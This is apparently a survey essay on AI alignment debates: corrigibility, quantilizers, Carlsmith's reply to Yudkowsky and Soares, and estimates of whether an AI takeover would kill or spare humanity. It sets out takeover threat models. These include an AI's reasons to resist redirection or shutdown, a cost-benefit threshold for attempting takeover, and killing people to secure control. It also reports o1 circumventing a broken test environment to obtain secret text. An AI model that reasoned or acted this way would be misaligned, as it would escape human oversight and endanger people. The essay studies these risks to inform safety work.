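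Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that is good at steering towards an outcome has a reason to stop people from redirecting it. They think corrigibility therefore requires "a certain sort of injury to its steering abilities", and that this injury would be hard to maintain as the AI improves.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tries to remove an AI's reason to resist updates to its goals. The AI predicts how much reward it would get if it could block an update at no cost. If it accepts the update, that prediction determines its reward, so it gains nothing by blocking the update. In two gridworlds, which are small artificial worlds made of squares, agents learned goals designed this way and behaved as intended.

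In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proves a result about the off-switch game, in which a robot decides whether to let a person switch it off. The robot has five separate goals, ranked from highest to lowest priority: deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. No gain on a lower goal can make up for a loss on a higher one.

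These results are good evidence that corrigibility isn't self-contradictory. But the designers decide exactly what counts as success for the agent, and the harder problem is whether a large trained model would come to care about precisely that. Carlsmith notes that strict priorities also often lead an agent to obsess over whatever comes first, especially when outcomes are uncertain. For example, an AI whose first priority is never to lie might devote itself to reducing the tiny probability that something it says will count as a lie.

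### Choosing less than the best

Wrong values do the most damage when an AI searches hardest for what they favour, as the theorems about imperfect goals show. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed when she was a researcher at MIRI, limits the search. It works as follows:

1. Start with a source of ordinary options that are rarely disastrous, such as the things a human worker might do.
2. Score the options by the imperfect goal.
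3. Keep only the best-scoring fraction $q$, for example the top 10%.
4. Choose at random among those, in the proportions in which the source produces them.

In the earlier example, one in 10,000 of a source's answers is harmful but gets the highest score. Suppose the other answers' scores are accurate and their quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of one unit. Suppose also that the harmful answer does 100 units of damage.

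| Fraction kept | Average quality of a harmless answer | Chance of the harmful answer | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.01% | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% | 1.65 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1% | 1.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 10% | −6.9 |
| Only the very best | – | 100% | −100 |

A quantilizer can multiply the probability of any option by at most $1/q$. So if choosing from the ordinary source causes expected harm $C$, the quantilizer causes expected harm of at most $C/q$. This holds even if nobody knows which options are harmful or what is wrong with the goal.

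Quantilizing reduces performance. The best harmless answer among 10,000 would be worth about 3.9 units on average, so keeping the top 1% gives up roughly 30% of the possible improvement, and keeping the top 10% gives up more than half. The loss is much larger for tasks that people can't already do. If one human research plan in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1% of human plans will pick a cure at most once in ten million attempts. Developers who want cures will be tempted to lower $q$ or to use a source of more unusual plans, and either change weakens the guarantee.

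The risk also grows with repeated use. Someone who asks the 1% quantilizer for 100 answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. That may be tolerable if people can undo the harm, as they usually can with a bad paragraph. Quantilizers therefore look useful for tasks that a good human could do on a lucky day and where mistakes are reversible. They don't provide a safe superintelligence, and they don't stop somebody else from building a maximiser.

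### Leaving people room

An AI could also have odd values but respect other agents' right to run their own affairs. It wouldn't need to know whether people prefer music to mathematics, because it would leave the choice to them. If it reserved one galaxy for people and stayed out, its mistakes about beauty or fun would affect only the other galaxies. A nice AI, in Carlsmith's sense, tries to promote what people want and may misjudge it, whereas this AI mostly has to avoid interfering. Several AIs might enforce the arrangement among themselves, because each would want the others to respect its territory.

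But what counts as "interfering" depends on human judgements. An AI could offer people entertainment so absorbing that they lost interest in everything else, without forcing anyone to do anything. People would also want the AI to leave them alone in some respects and protect them in others, for instance from a neighbour with a new kind of weapon. Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People want to preserve nature, but many would remove the parasites that eat other animals alive if they had the power. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve people might also want to change them to suit its other preferences.

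So an AI that respects people's autonomy could be safe despite errors in its other values, but not despite many errors in how it understands autonomy. That is still an improvement if respect for autonomy is easier to learn than the whole of human morality, which is plausible but unproven. It probably also matters whether the AI tries to increase autonomy or treats it as a limit on its own actions. An AI trying to increase autonomy might create billions of people and have them make trivial choices all day, while one that treats it as a limit would decline to override the people who exist.

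### Carlsmith on alien motivations

Carlsmith published his essay on human-like motivations in November 2025 as a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He reconstructs their central argument in four steps:

1. AIs built with anything like current techniques will have a tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to produce highly rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What these AIs want most will be a world that people would consider basically worthless.
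3. A superintelligent AI with such drives will be able to take over the world and pursue what it wants very hard.
4. Building superintelligence with these techniques will therefore lead to a worthless world.

Carlsmith sees this as a special case of an older argument, in which the AI's motivations merely aren't exactly right. Yudkowsky says the book puts little emphasis on the fragility of value because current technology is too crude to come that close to the right values. He expects an AI to get some parts of the goal roughly right in training, then find that something very different from what its developers hoped for satisfies those parts best.

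Carlsmith has doubts about the first step. Early in training, language models learn what honesty and helpfulness are, so later training can build on those concepts. Our ancestors had no concept of reproductive fitness for evolution to build on in the same way. He also complains that pessimists count an AI's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence but ignore its good behaviour. Still, he finds it plausible that AIs will have alien drives, and he grants that slightly wrong long-term goals, pursued extremely hard, lead to a nearly worthless world.

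He doesn't think developers therefore need to get such goals exactly right. They would if they were building what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign, the AI mentioned earlier that runs the galaxies without human input. But Carlsmith thinks nobody should try to build one, and that developers should instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, which includes not resisting shutdown or seizing power.

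**When would an AI try to take over?** In Carlsmith's framework, whether an AI tries to take over depends on how content it is with its best peaceful option, how averse it is to the means of taking over, how much it minds failing, and how much it wants the power. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will have at least one that is open-ended, so it will always have some use for more matter and energy. Carlsmith replies that wanting power a little is enough only if taking it has almost no downside for the AI. If cooperation is worth 90 to an AI, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one 0, it should try only if its chance of success is above 90%. Any aversion to the means raises that threshold. People can therefore make a takeover less attractive by restricting what the AI can do, as well as by shaping what it wants.

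Carlsmith hopes that AIs will reject rogue actions because of what the actions are, rather than because of their consequences. Someone who refuses to lie for this kind of reason won't tell one lie now even to avoid telling five later. Similarly, an AI would check whether each action follows its instructions, and would obey now even if that led to its being shut down and unable to obey later. It could still work towards a distant outcome if instructed to, such as a company's profits over ten years, but it would have no plan of its own for the galaxies.

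Unlike the powerful AIs Yudkowsky expects, an AI with this kind of prohibition doesn't maximise one consistent utility function over time, so in theory someone could exploit it with a clever sequence of bets. Carlsmith isn't much troubled by this because the practical disadvantage may be small. He points out that charisma and energy seem to help a person succeed far more than immunity to such bets does.

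### Honesty and "schmonesty"

Carlsmith explains why this kind of safety tolerates errors by comparing an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly alien concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second AI will behave differently from the first in some cases, but those may not include the dangerous cases it actually meets, and the difference may not involve trying to seize power. Similarly, we can trust two people to manage a company's accounts even if they disagree about whether some elaborate evasion counts as a lie.

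Carlsmith also thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising cats than designing the ultimate cat. An image classifier can identify cats in unfamiliar photographs, even though someone could alter a picture to fool it without fooling a human. Its errors would matter much more if we asked for the most cat-like image possible, as with the highest-scoring face. An AI that did look for the most schmonest action might do something bizarre, but it would have no special reason to take over the world, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal gives an AI such a reason.

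He says pessimists need an argument that *corrigibility* is fragile. They would have to show that an AI whose standards for choosing actions differ slightly from corrigible ones will probably seek power in catastrophic ways once it can, even if it behaved exactly like a corrigible AI in training. He hasn't seen such an argument.

I think he is right that the book's argument has a gap here, but the cat comparison may be too reassuring. The photographs don't come from a system that is trying to get past the classifier, whereas an AI that has to make money without breaking its rules will search for profitable plans, and some of the most profitable may be rogue plans that the rules fail to catch. If its prohibitions miss one rogue plan in a million and it considers ten million rogue plans, about ten get through, and it may well choose one of them because it is the most profitable. Carlsmith calls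 this the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem and considers it one of the two biggest problems for corrigibility. The other is giving prohibitions the right weight, since the AI will break them when the stakes are high if they are too weak, and will be too cautious to be useful if they are too strong. One of his readers also suspected that training would add prohibitions only as an outer shell around a planner that still treated an order to stop as an obstacle.

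None of this helps if the AI is only pretending to be aligned. Carlsmith's plan has four steps. First, developers get the AI to follow instructions in situations where it can do no serious harm. Second, they make sure it isn't faking. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict it. Fourth, they give it instructions that exclude rogue behaviour when the dangerous situations arrive. Alien drives make the second and third steps harder, because people find alien behaviour difficult to predict.

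### Why intermediate AIs face a lower standard

Carlsmith is most hopeful about AIs that can do a lot of useful research, including research on alignment, but can't easily take over the world. They have fewer ways to go rogue, so there are fewer hard cases their prohibitions have to cover. They also have another reason not to attempt a takeover, because it would probably fail. People can still check much of their work, and if a few copies did go rogue, the rest could help deal with them.

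Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's intelligence only while it has no opportunity to go rogue, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom. The AI they released would then be no more intelligent than the one they tested. This seems sensible, though a developer in a race may not be willing to take the time.

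Carlsmith is much closer to his opponents on superintelligence. He thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on a superintelligent AI's strange drives to keep it from seizing power, even if that might work. The intermediate AIs are supposed to do the research that makes this unnecessary, perhaps by finding a way to build AI whose motivations people can control more precisely. On this view, the target is fairly large for now, and people should find a better method before it shrinks.

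### Correcting AIs before they run everything

Katja Grace asks whether people can correct AIs faster than AIs gain influence. If one AI abruptly takes over, its errors become permanent. If AIs gradually become a larger part of the world, people can keep modifying them, replacing them and changing their roles. The outcome then depends on how well people have corrected the AIs' values by the time AIs make most of the decisions.

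If AIs make 1% of important decisions and their share doubles every year, they will make all of them in a little under seven years. If people halve the remaining error in the AIs' values every year, about 1% of the original error will be left by then. If each halving takes three years, about 22% will be left. Grace thinks a future shaped by the leftover errors might still be a wondrous utopia, though not the best one imaginable. Whether 22% would be good enough depends on which kinds of errors are left.

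Grace points out that many powerful things, such as corporations and political processes, already don't share broad human values, and that laws and social pressure keep correcting them. She doesn't find it obvious that imperfect AIs would be worse. But those pressures work partly because a corporation needs human workers, who can refuse or resign, and human customers, who can go elsewhere. Legislation also often takes years, and the people making the corrections may come to rely for information on AIs that have the same faults.

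On the other hand, AIs can also speed up correction. If Christiano is right about corrigible AIs, each generation will help people find the errors in the next, and the time needed to halve the error will get shorter. People can also decide how quickly to hand decisions over. In the example with slow correction, letting the AIs' share of decisions double only every three years reduces the remaining error from 22% to 1%, the same improvement as correcting the AIs three times as fast.

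## Would an AI with the wrong values leave people alive?

If people fail to correct AIs in time, AIs with the wrong values could take control. Yudkowsky and Soares's book claims that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The forum post *IABIED Book Review* quotes this sentence as the book's central thesis. Other researchers also think an AI takeover would be a disaster, but they think it could well leave many people alive.

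In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt uses "takeover" to mean that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power by means other than deals with people that the AIs largely keep. Most of the arguments below assume a takeover and don't address how likely one is.

### An AI that doesn't care either way

Soares's 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* is about an AI that is completely indifferent to people but has uses for the matter and energy they depend on. Soares argues that the AI can mine asteroids and use Earth's resources too, in reply to the common objection that it could leave Earth alone because the rest of the universe contains far more of both. It will burn the biosphere for fuel if this yields more energy than it takes, because the extra energy lets it expand into space slightly sooner and reach more galaxies before the expansion of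 the universe carries them out of reach. It could also surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would kill everyone by letting Earth freeze.

An indifferent AI might also kill people to stop them from creating a rival. People who have built one superintelligence could build another with different goals, and Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them well enough to prevent this. One commenter objected that even several superintelligent guards for each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. That seems right for an AI that has already taken control, but the threat of rivals matters more while the AI is still fighting for it.

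Humans have kept animals alive because they are useful or because people like them. Soares suggests that cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn the matter in a cow into something more useful than a cow. The horse population fell sharply after cars were invented, and the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. People couldn't count on staying useful to an AI that could rearrange their atoms into better workers, so they would need it to care about them.

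### The price of a little sunlight

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), puts a number on what an AI would give up. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius $R$ of about 6.4 million metres at a distance $d$ of about 150 billion metres. It therefore receives this share of the Sun's light:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R^2}{4d^2} \approx 4.5 \times 10^{-10}$$

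An AI that enclosed the Sun but left a gap for Earth would lose less than half a billionth of the Sun's energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but that gives him no reason to spend it on something he doesn't want. Yudkowsky uses the comparison to answer people who think superintelligence is safe because the solar system is so large. It doesn't show that an AI wouldn't care about people, which he argues elsewhere.

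Keeping only the people alive would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth, or two parts in $10^{15}$ of the Sun's output. Farms would need much more, because crops waste most of the light that falls on them. An AI could therefore keep people alive even in a much smaller solar system, but it would have no reason to use even this little energy on them unless it cared about them.

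People probably couldn't buy their sunlight from an AI. Economists often point out that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes ten hotdogs in six hours and fifteen buns in four, while Sylvania takes ten hours to make either batch. If each wants 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, they need only 25 and 45. But this assumes that Sylvania goes on existing. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, so if it could save two by seizing Sylvania's land, it would be better off doing that. Similarly, an AI would sell people their sunlight only if they could produce more with it, by the AI's standards, than the AI could, which would be surprising.

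An unambitious AI might not want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI took one solar panel into the woods and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that solve hard problems, and training on hard problems rewards persistence. He cites OpenAI's 2024 model o1. During a security test, the program o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start, so o1 found a way to start it and got the secret text from it. A lazy AI might even build a hard-working one to save itself effort. People could therefore rely on unambitious AIs only if every powerful AI were like that, or if the unambitious ones restrained the rest.

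### The argument from slight concern

Christiano replied to *But why would the AI kill us?* that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. Sparing them would mainly slow it down. An AI that builds industry as fast as possible will ruin the conditions people need to live, and he thinks that keeping Earth habitable would delay it by something more like a month than a year. Because the AI would lose so little by sparing people, even a very weak preference for or against them would matter more than the resources. Christiano therefore considers it crucial whether an AI would care slightly about people, and he complained that the post didn't address this. Soares answered that he had only wanted to explain what an indifferent AI would do.

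Greenblatt's estimates are similar. He expects that sparing people would delay the AIs by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they will eventually have. The ways of sparing people that use the fewest resources are not very attractive. An AI with a little concern for people might leave Earth's environment intact, but it might also move everyone into shelters and boil the oceans. Uploading people, which means scanning their brains and running them as software, might use only a trillionth of those resources.

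The argument assumes that the AI is patient. Suppose instead that it values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait. A month's delay then costs it about 0.08% of what it wants, which is roughly 800,000 times as much as a billionth. (Greenblatt adds that an impatient AI has less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal from people.)

It also assumes that the AI isn't competing with other AIs. If each AI's industry doubles every week, an AI that stops for four weeks ends up with a sixteenth of what its rival has. The delay would barely reduce what AIs get as a group, but the AI that stopped could lose nearly all of its share to the rival. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If several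 AIs share power, they could agree to slow down together, so whether people live might depend on how well the AIs negotiate.

Finally, an AI might want to spare people but never get around to it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny goals unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take few resources. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely for an AI.

### Two ways to care a little

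In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter objected that an AI that cares slightly about people might not spend even a small share of its resources on them. Unless they want variety, someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents will buy only peaches, rather than filling 1% of the fruit bowl with apples.

To illustrate the objection, suppose an AI could eventually reach a billion galaxies, each with a hundred billion stars, and that sparing people means giving up a billionth of those stars, or one galaxy's worth. An AI that values human survival as much as a million stars will refuse, because it would have to give up a hundred thousand times that many. But an AI willing to give up a millionth of whatever it has can spare people with only a thousandth of the stars it is willing to give up. Both AIs care slightly about people, but in a larger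 universe the first becomes less likely to spare them, while the second is willing to give up more stars for them.

Greenblatt replied that he had meant the second kind of concern. He thinks it is fairly natural, since even people who try to maximise the good in the world probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. Several commenters thought it much less natural for an AI trained by reinforcement learning, which might compare possible arrangements of matter and choose the best. Their objection seems right about an AI like that, but less convincing about one that also has rules or loyalties concerning existing people, which wouldn't treat killing them as just another way to free up matter.

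### Would an AI have the right kind of concern?

Christiano's best evidence is that humans care a little about many things. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on the environment, on helping aliens, or even on gods they don't believe in. He is particularly interested in the desire for weaker creatures to get what they themselves want. Humans feel some of this towards animals, even though evolution didn't select them for kindness. Developers train AIs to imitate humans and to be good to them, so Christiano doesn't see why AIs would have a million times less of this desire.

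Humans are only one example, so they can't show how common kindness is among possible minds, and their treatment of farm animals might weaken even that example. But the example does make it hard to justify near-certainty that AIs will have no kindness. Greenblatt initially put the probability that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive at about 85%, counting both its own concern and incentives from others. A reader of the Redwood Research notes who shared many of his intuitions put it at no more than 10–15%. Both numbers are guesses about minds nobody has seen. Current models' stated preferences can't settle the question, because models often don't act on the outcomes they rank highly.

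In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant for the sake of argument that an AI picks up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want", and that it spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on this. They still think the hope is probably an illusion. Their main reason is the distinction, mentioned earlier, between having only some human values and having all of them at a low weight. We can write the second case as

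$$U = A + wH$$

where $A$ is everything else the AI wants, $H$ is the whole of human values and $w$ is a very small number. If this AI sets aside a small budget for $H$, it spends the budget just as people would want. In the case Yudkowsky and Soares expect, the AI has

$$U = A + wP$$

where $P$ resembles human values in some respects. The AI then finds whatever scores highest on $P$ within the budget, and the fragility of value applies again on a smaller scale. A low weight limits how much of the universe people receive, but does nothing to correct the AI's idea of what is good for them.

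They also expect $A$ to distort $P$, so that an AI that wanted to preserve people would probably edit them to suit its other preferences. The supplement says, "Caring about us in the right way is a narrow target."

Christiano disagreed with Soares about this in 2023. He pointed out that someone who tries to help another creature, and finds that it hates the help, normally tries something else. The helper can avoid killing the creature without working out its ideal values. Soares was more worried about creatures that accept each step and end up somewhere they would have rejected at the start. The discussion did move him somewhat towards expecting a misaligned AI to keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

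That concession matters because the two men were partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky and Soares give strong reasons to doubt that slight concern would produce a good life for people. The same reasons are weaker grounds for doubting that people would survive at all, since an AI that governs people badly or tries to improve them still keeps them alive. But distorted concern could also be fatal. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care about "something kinda like humans" and build an optimised imitation, and he counts this as killing the originals. People have a good chance of surviving if the AI cares about the particular people who are alive, as a friend would, but an AI that cares about creatures of a certain type may prefer to make better ones.

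### Someone else might pay

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them because somebody else would reward it for doing so. In the simplest case, the AI expects to meet aliens and preserves people in case the aliens want them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store and sell records of human brains.

The more speculative versions involve acausal trade, in which agents who can't communicate cooperate because each can predict what the other would do. In a large enough universe, other civilisations might have aligned their AIs and be willing to use some of their resources to help people elsewhere. Christiano suggests that they could simulate AIs which wrongly believe they have won, and reward the ones that treat the losers kindly. A real AI that couldn't rule out being in such a simulation would have a selfish reason to be kind. Sparing people would take so few of its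 resources that even a small chance of a reward could be enough reason to do it.

This depends on many assumptions about distant agents and about how an AI would reason. The potential buyers might have better uses for their resources, and they may have little to offer if few civilisations succeed at alignment. They might also want something different from what people want. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one commenter thought that stored copies would appeal to more buyers than a living population, since a buyer could revive them later. The commenter also compared the situation to Pascal's wager with several gods who demand different things. Greenblatt replied that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted something that people considered as bad as death.

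Later in that discussion, he estimated the two motives separately. He gave about a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than one part in ten billion of their resources on keeping people alive. He gave about a 75% chance that trade would make this worthwhile, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Much of his hope for human survival therefore comes from trade, the more speculative motive. Stored copies of people that nobody ever runs wouldn't count as survival, and Greenblatt agrees that those people would be dead.

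### Killing people to gain control

An AI's slight concern for people protects them much less during a takeover than afterward. An AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for people won't accept a 1% lower chance of winning, because that is an expected loss ten million times as large. If killing most people makes success noticeably more likely, an AI will kill them unless their survival is one of its main aims.

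Whether killing people would help an AI take control depends on how powerful it is. A very powerful AI could probably take control without killing anyone, and Christiano thinks it could protect itself from people afterwards using much less than a trillionth of its resources. An AI only slightly more capable than humanity would have to guard against missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. It might release an engineered virus, or threaten mass killing to make people surrender and then carry out the threat. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people before one succeeded.

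Greenblatt observes that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and thinks this partly carries over to AIs. Mass killing provokes resistance, and an AI may do better to gather power quietly and keep some human allies for a while. Other commenters reply that coup leaders spare the population because they want subjects to rule over, which an AI may not want. The difference is real, but an AI that still relied on human workers for electricity and computer chips would have a similar reason to spare people. The most dangerous period might be after robots can replace those workers but before the AI is safe from human resistance.

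An AI could also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. People feature so heavily in its training that it might develop strange preferences about them. Greenblatt gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

### "Most people die" and "everyone dies"

Researchers' probabilities are easy to misread because each refers to a different event. The earlier figures in this table come from comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, and the 2025 figures come from the Redwood Research notes. All are conditional on a takeover happening.

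| Estimate | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Billions of people die | About 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | AI kills more than 99% of people | 50% |
| Greenblatt, 2023 | AI kills literally everyone | About 33% |
| Greenblatt, revised comment | AI kills more than 50% of people | 40% |
| Greenblatt, revised comment | AI kills more than 99% of people | 20% |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Every human is dead within 300 years | About 25% |

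Greenblatt also estimated in 2025 that about half of all living people would die in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes. This isn't a prediction that half of humanity will die. He gives extinction a probability of 25%, and expects an average of 35% of people to die in the other cases:

$$0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.35 \approx 0.51$$

Most of his extinction estimate comes from industrial expansion. He starts with the 85% chance that the AI has a small motivation to spare people and assumes that this motivation fails to save them about 20% of the time, which leaves about a 70% chance that the AI has the motivation and it is enough. After adjusting for the possibility that the AI cares much more about people or doesn't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone. The rest of his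 extinction estimate comes from the takeover itself and from AIs that want to harm people. He later became a little less optimistic and raised the chance that expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

These numbers also depend on how Greenblatt defines death. In his 2023 comment, an AI that let everyone live a normal lifespan but then ended civilisation wouldn't count as having killed anyone. In his 2025 notes, "death" includes changing someone without their informed consent into an extremely different person, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of the AI. Uploading doesn't count as death if the person agrees or would be fine with it on reflection. People rewired this way would be dead by Greenblatt's definition but survivors in the sense used here. His figures would therefore imply a somewhat higher chance of survival in this sense, though a lower one for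 anyone who doesn't consider uploads people.

The book's prediction is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, whereas the estimates in the table are for what happens if AIs take over. Someone who thought superintelligence had a 50% chance of leading to a takeover, and accepted Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover, would put the chance of extinction by this route at 12.5%. They could still consider a takeover a catastrophe, as Greenblatt does. He thinks people should act much the same whether the chance of extinction after a takeover is 10% or 90%, because they would lose control of their future either way.

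His numbers imply a large region of outcomes in which alignment fails but some people live. The strongest reason to believe in this region is that sparing people would take only a small share of an AI's resources. That share is easier to estimate than an AI's motives, and Yudkowsky's own calculation also suggests it is small. The size of the region is much less certain, because it depends on whether AIs would have the kind of concern that leads them to give up those resources, and on what happens before they are secure enough to do so.

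## What could people lose while staying alive, and could it be worse than extinction?

Some people might live through an AI takeover, because sparing them would take so few of the AI's resources. What they kept would depend on which human values the AI had acquired and how it had distorted them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a range of possibilities in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They offer these as illustrations, not predictions, since they doubt that events will start down this path and expect a much weirder route if they do. The illustrations are still worth comparing, because people could recover from only some of the losses. To recover, they would have to notice the loss, mind it, and have enough power to reverse it.

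### What survivors might lose

An AI that has every human value except the desire for novelty might give people the same best day forever. Yudkowsky and Soares don't find this plausible, because engineers skilled enough to get everything right except novelty could almost surely have stopped the AI from acting before they had finished. People in this world would still have everything they needed to live differently, but whether they did might depend on whether they remembered the previous day. People who remember a thousand identical days will complain, and an AI with all their other values would presumably listen. The repetition can last only if the AI also stops people from wanting anything else, by wiping their memories or removing their capacity for boredom.

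An AI could also change people until they suited it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with one drive a little like curiosity and another a little like conservationism, which some observers take as a sign that it is becoming humane. Once it becomes superintelligent, it pursues its strange curiosity without being conscious and preserves a version of humanity that it has edited to be more palatable. Recovery is very unlikely because the edit can remove people's desire to undo it. Even if the AI kept perfect records of the original people, they would be restored only if someone wanted them back. A slower version, in which the AI only nudges the way people change, might be even harder to detect, because human values shift over the centuries anyway and the people living through it might see the change as moral progress.

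The AI that enforces the values of the 2020s has almost the opposite fault. It treats people's current opinions as final, so people can't live by anything they learn later. A similar AI from the 1720s might still be enforcing laws on slavery and witchcraft. People living under such an AI would know what they were missing but lack the power to change it. However, many people in the 2020s think that they and their descendants should be free to change their minds, and an AI that copied their values faithfully would copy that too. To enforce the values of the 2020s forever, the AI would have to learn people's moral verdicts without the standards they use to revise them.

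Wishes go wrong when an AI gives people what they ask for and ignores what they would want after thinking about it. Somebody might wish for the end of humanity, but Yudkowsky and Soares also describe outcomes that people survive. The AI might separate people so they can't kill one another and give each of them a limited number of wishes, and all but the most cautious would ruin their minds or their lives. Or it might build a small habitable world and satisfy all its inhabitants' apparent preferences, including a taste for spite and vengeance that they might otherwise have outgrown.

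Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wishes for. Even if everybody agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked best at the time but turned out to be dismally flawed. Recovery would depend on whether people could wish the mistake away. Someone who wishes for a palace and finds it lonely can do that, but someone who wishes never to feel dissatisfied again can't, because nothing will ever prompt them to try.

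People might also keep a small territory and lose all say over everything beyond it. This could happen if the AI cared about them in the right way but gave them very little weight. It could also care in the wrong way and give them few resources. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, the AI decides that it can't spare much matter for people, so it digitises their brains, puts them in a simulated environment and leaves them alone. It doesn't intend to be cruel, but it doesn't protect people from one another, and the first digital people to master the environment rule it as dictators until the stars die out.

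If the inhabitants of a small territory lived well, they might hardly notice their loss at first. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation with the best possible technology would need billions of years to reach 1% of the resources it could eventually use. Nearly all the loss therefore lies in the distant future. It is also the hardest part to reverse, because by then the AI will have used the galaxies for something else. Yudkowsky and Soares would regard this outcome as a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the inhabitants were happy.

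### Existential catastrophes without extinction

Philosophers counted outcomes like these as existential catastrophes long before language models existed. Bostrom's definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and also the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. He distinguishes four classes:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity, which means roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.
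- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed".
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, and later developments ruin them for good.

Bostrom uses "dismally" to mean that the outcome achieves only a small part of the value that was possible, and "irremediably" to mean that nobody can feasibly fix it afterwards. Most of the near misses above would be flawed realizations if they were permanent. Bostrom also thinks that permanently preventing people from transforming human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe. So he would presumably object to which changes an AI made to people, not to people changing.

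His classes don't divide futures by whether people survive, because by "humanity" he means Earth-originating intelligent life, not our biological species. One of his examples of flawed realization is a future in which machines have replaced biological intelligence but aren't conscious, so there is great wealth and arguably nobody to enjoy it. That future could fall into the same class as the happy terrarium, even though no humans survive in it.

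In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom called extinction a "bang" and a failure to regain or surpass present technology a "crunch". In a "shriek", the future realises only a sliver of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because a badly programmed superintelligence or an intolerant world government has taken over. He thought shrieks had substantial probability, while crunches seemed much less likely than bangs. In a "whimper", evolution or competition slowly erodes what people value. This might take a very long time, but Bostrom warned that early choices could start a process nobody could stop.

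Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". He also sorts dystopias by whether none, some or most of their inhabitants want them, which affects the chance of recovery. After a few thousand years, hardly any human would want the enforced values of the 2020s, and only the dictators would want the digital dictatorship. The edited people would want their dystopia, so nobody would oppose it.

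### Losing influence without a takeover

People could live comfortably and still have no influence over where the world is going. An AI could force this on them after a takeover, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that it could also happen without a takeover.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, striking and boycotting, but more because these systems need people to function. In the United States, pay for labour has accounted for about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending for about 70%, so the economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. Even harmful ideologies have limits, because one that destroys its followers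 tends to disappear with them.

Suppose AIs become better and cheaper than people at nearly every job. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, so most firms hand over the work to AIs, and then many of the decisions. People earn less and have less to spend, which gives firms less reason to make what people want. Governments come to rely on taxes from AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare them to rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income and depend less on their citizens. Automated police and soldiers are also less likely than human ones to refuse an order. Meanwhile, AIs produce more of what people read and watch, and become their advisers, friends and partners. All of this could happen without any AI planning it, even if each one does exactly what its owner asked.

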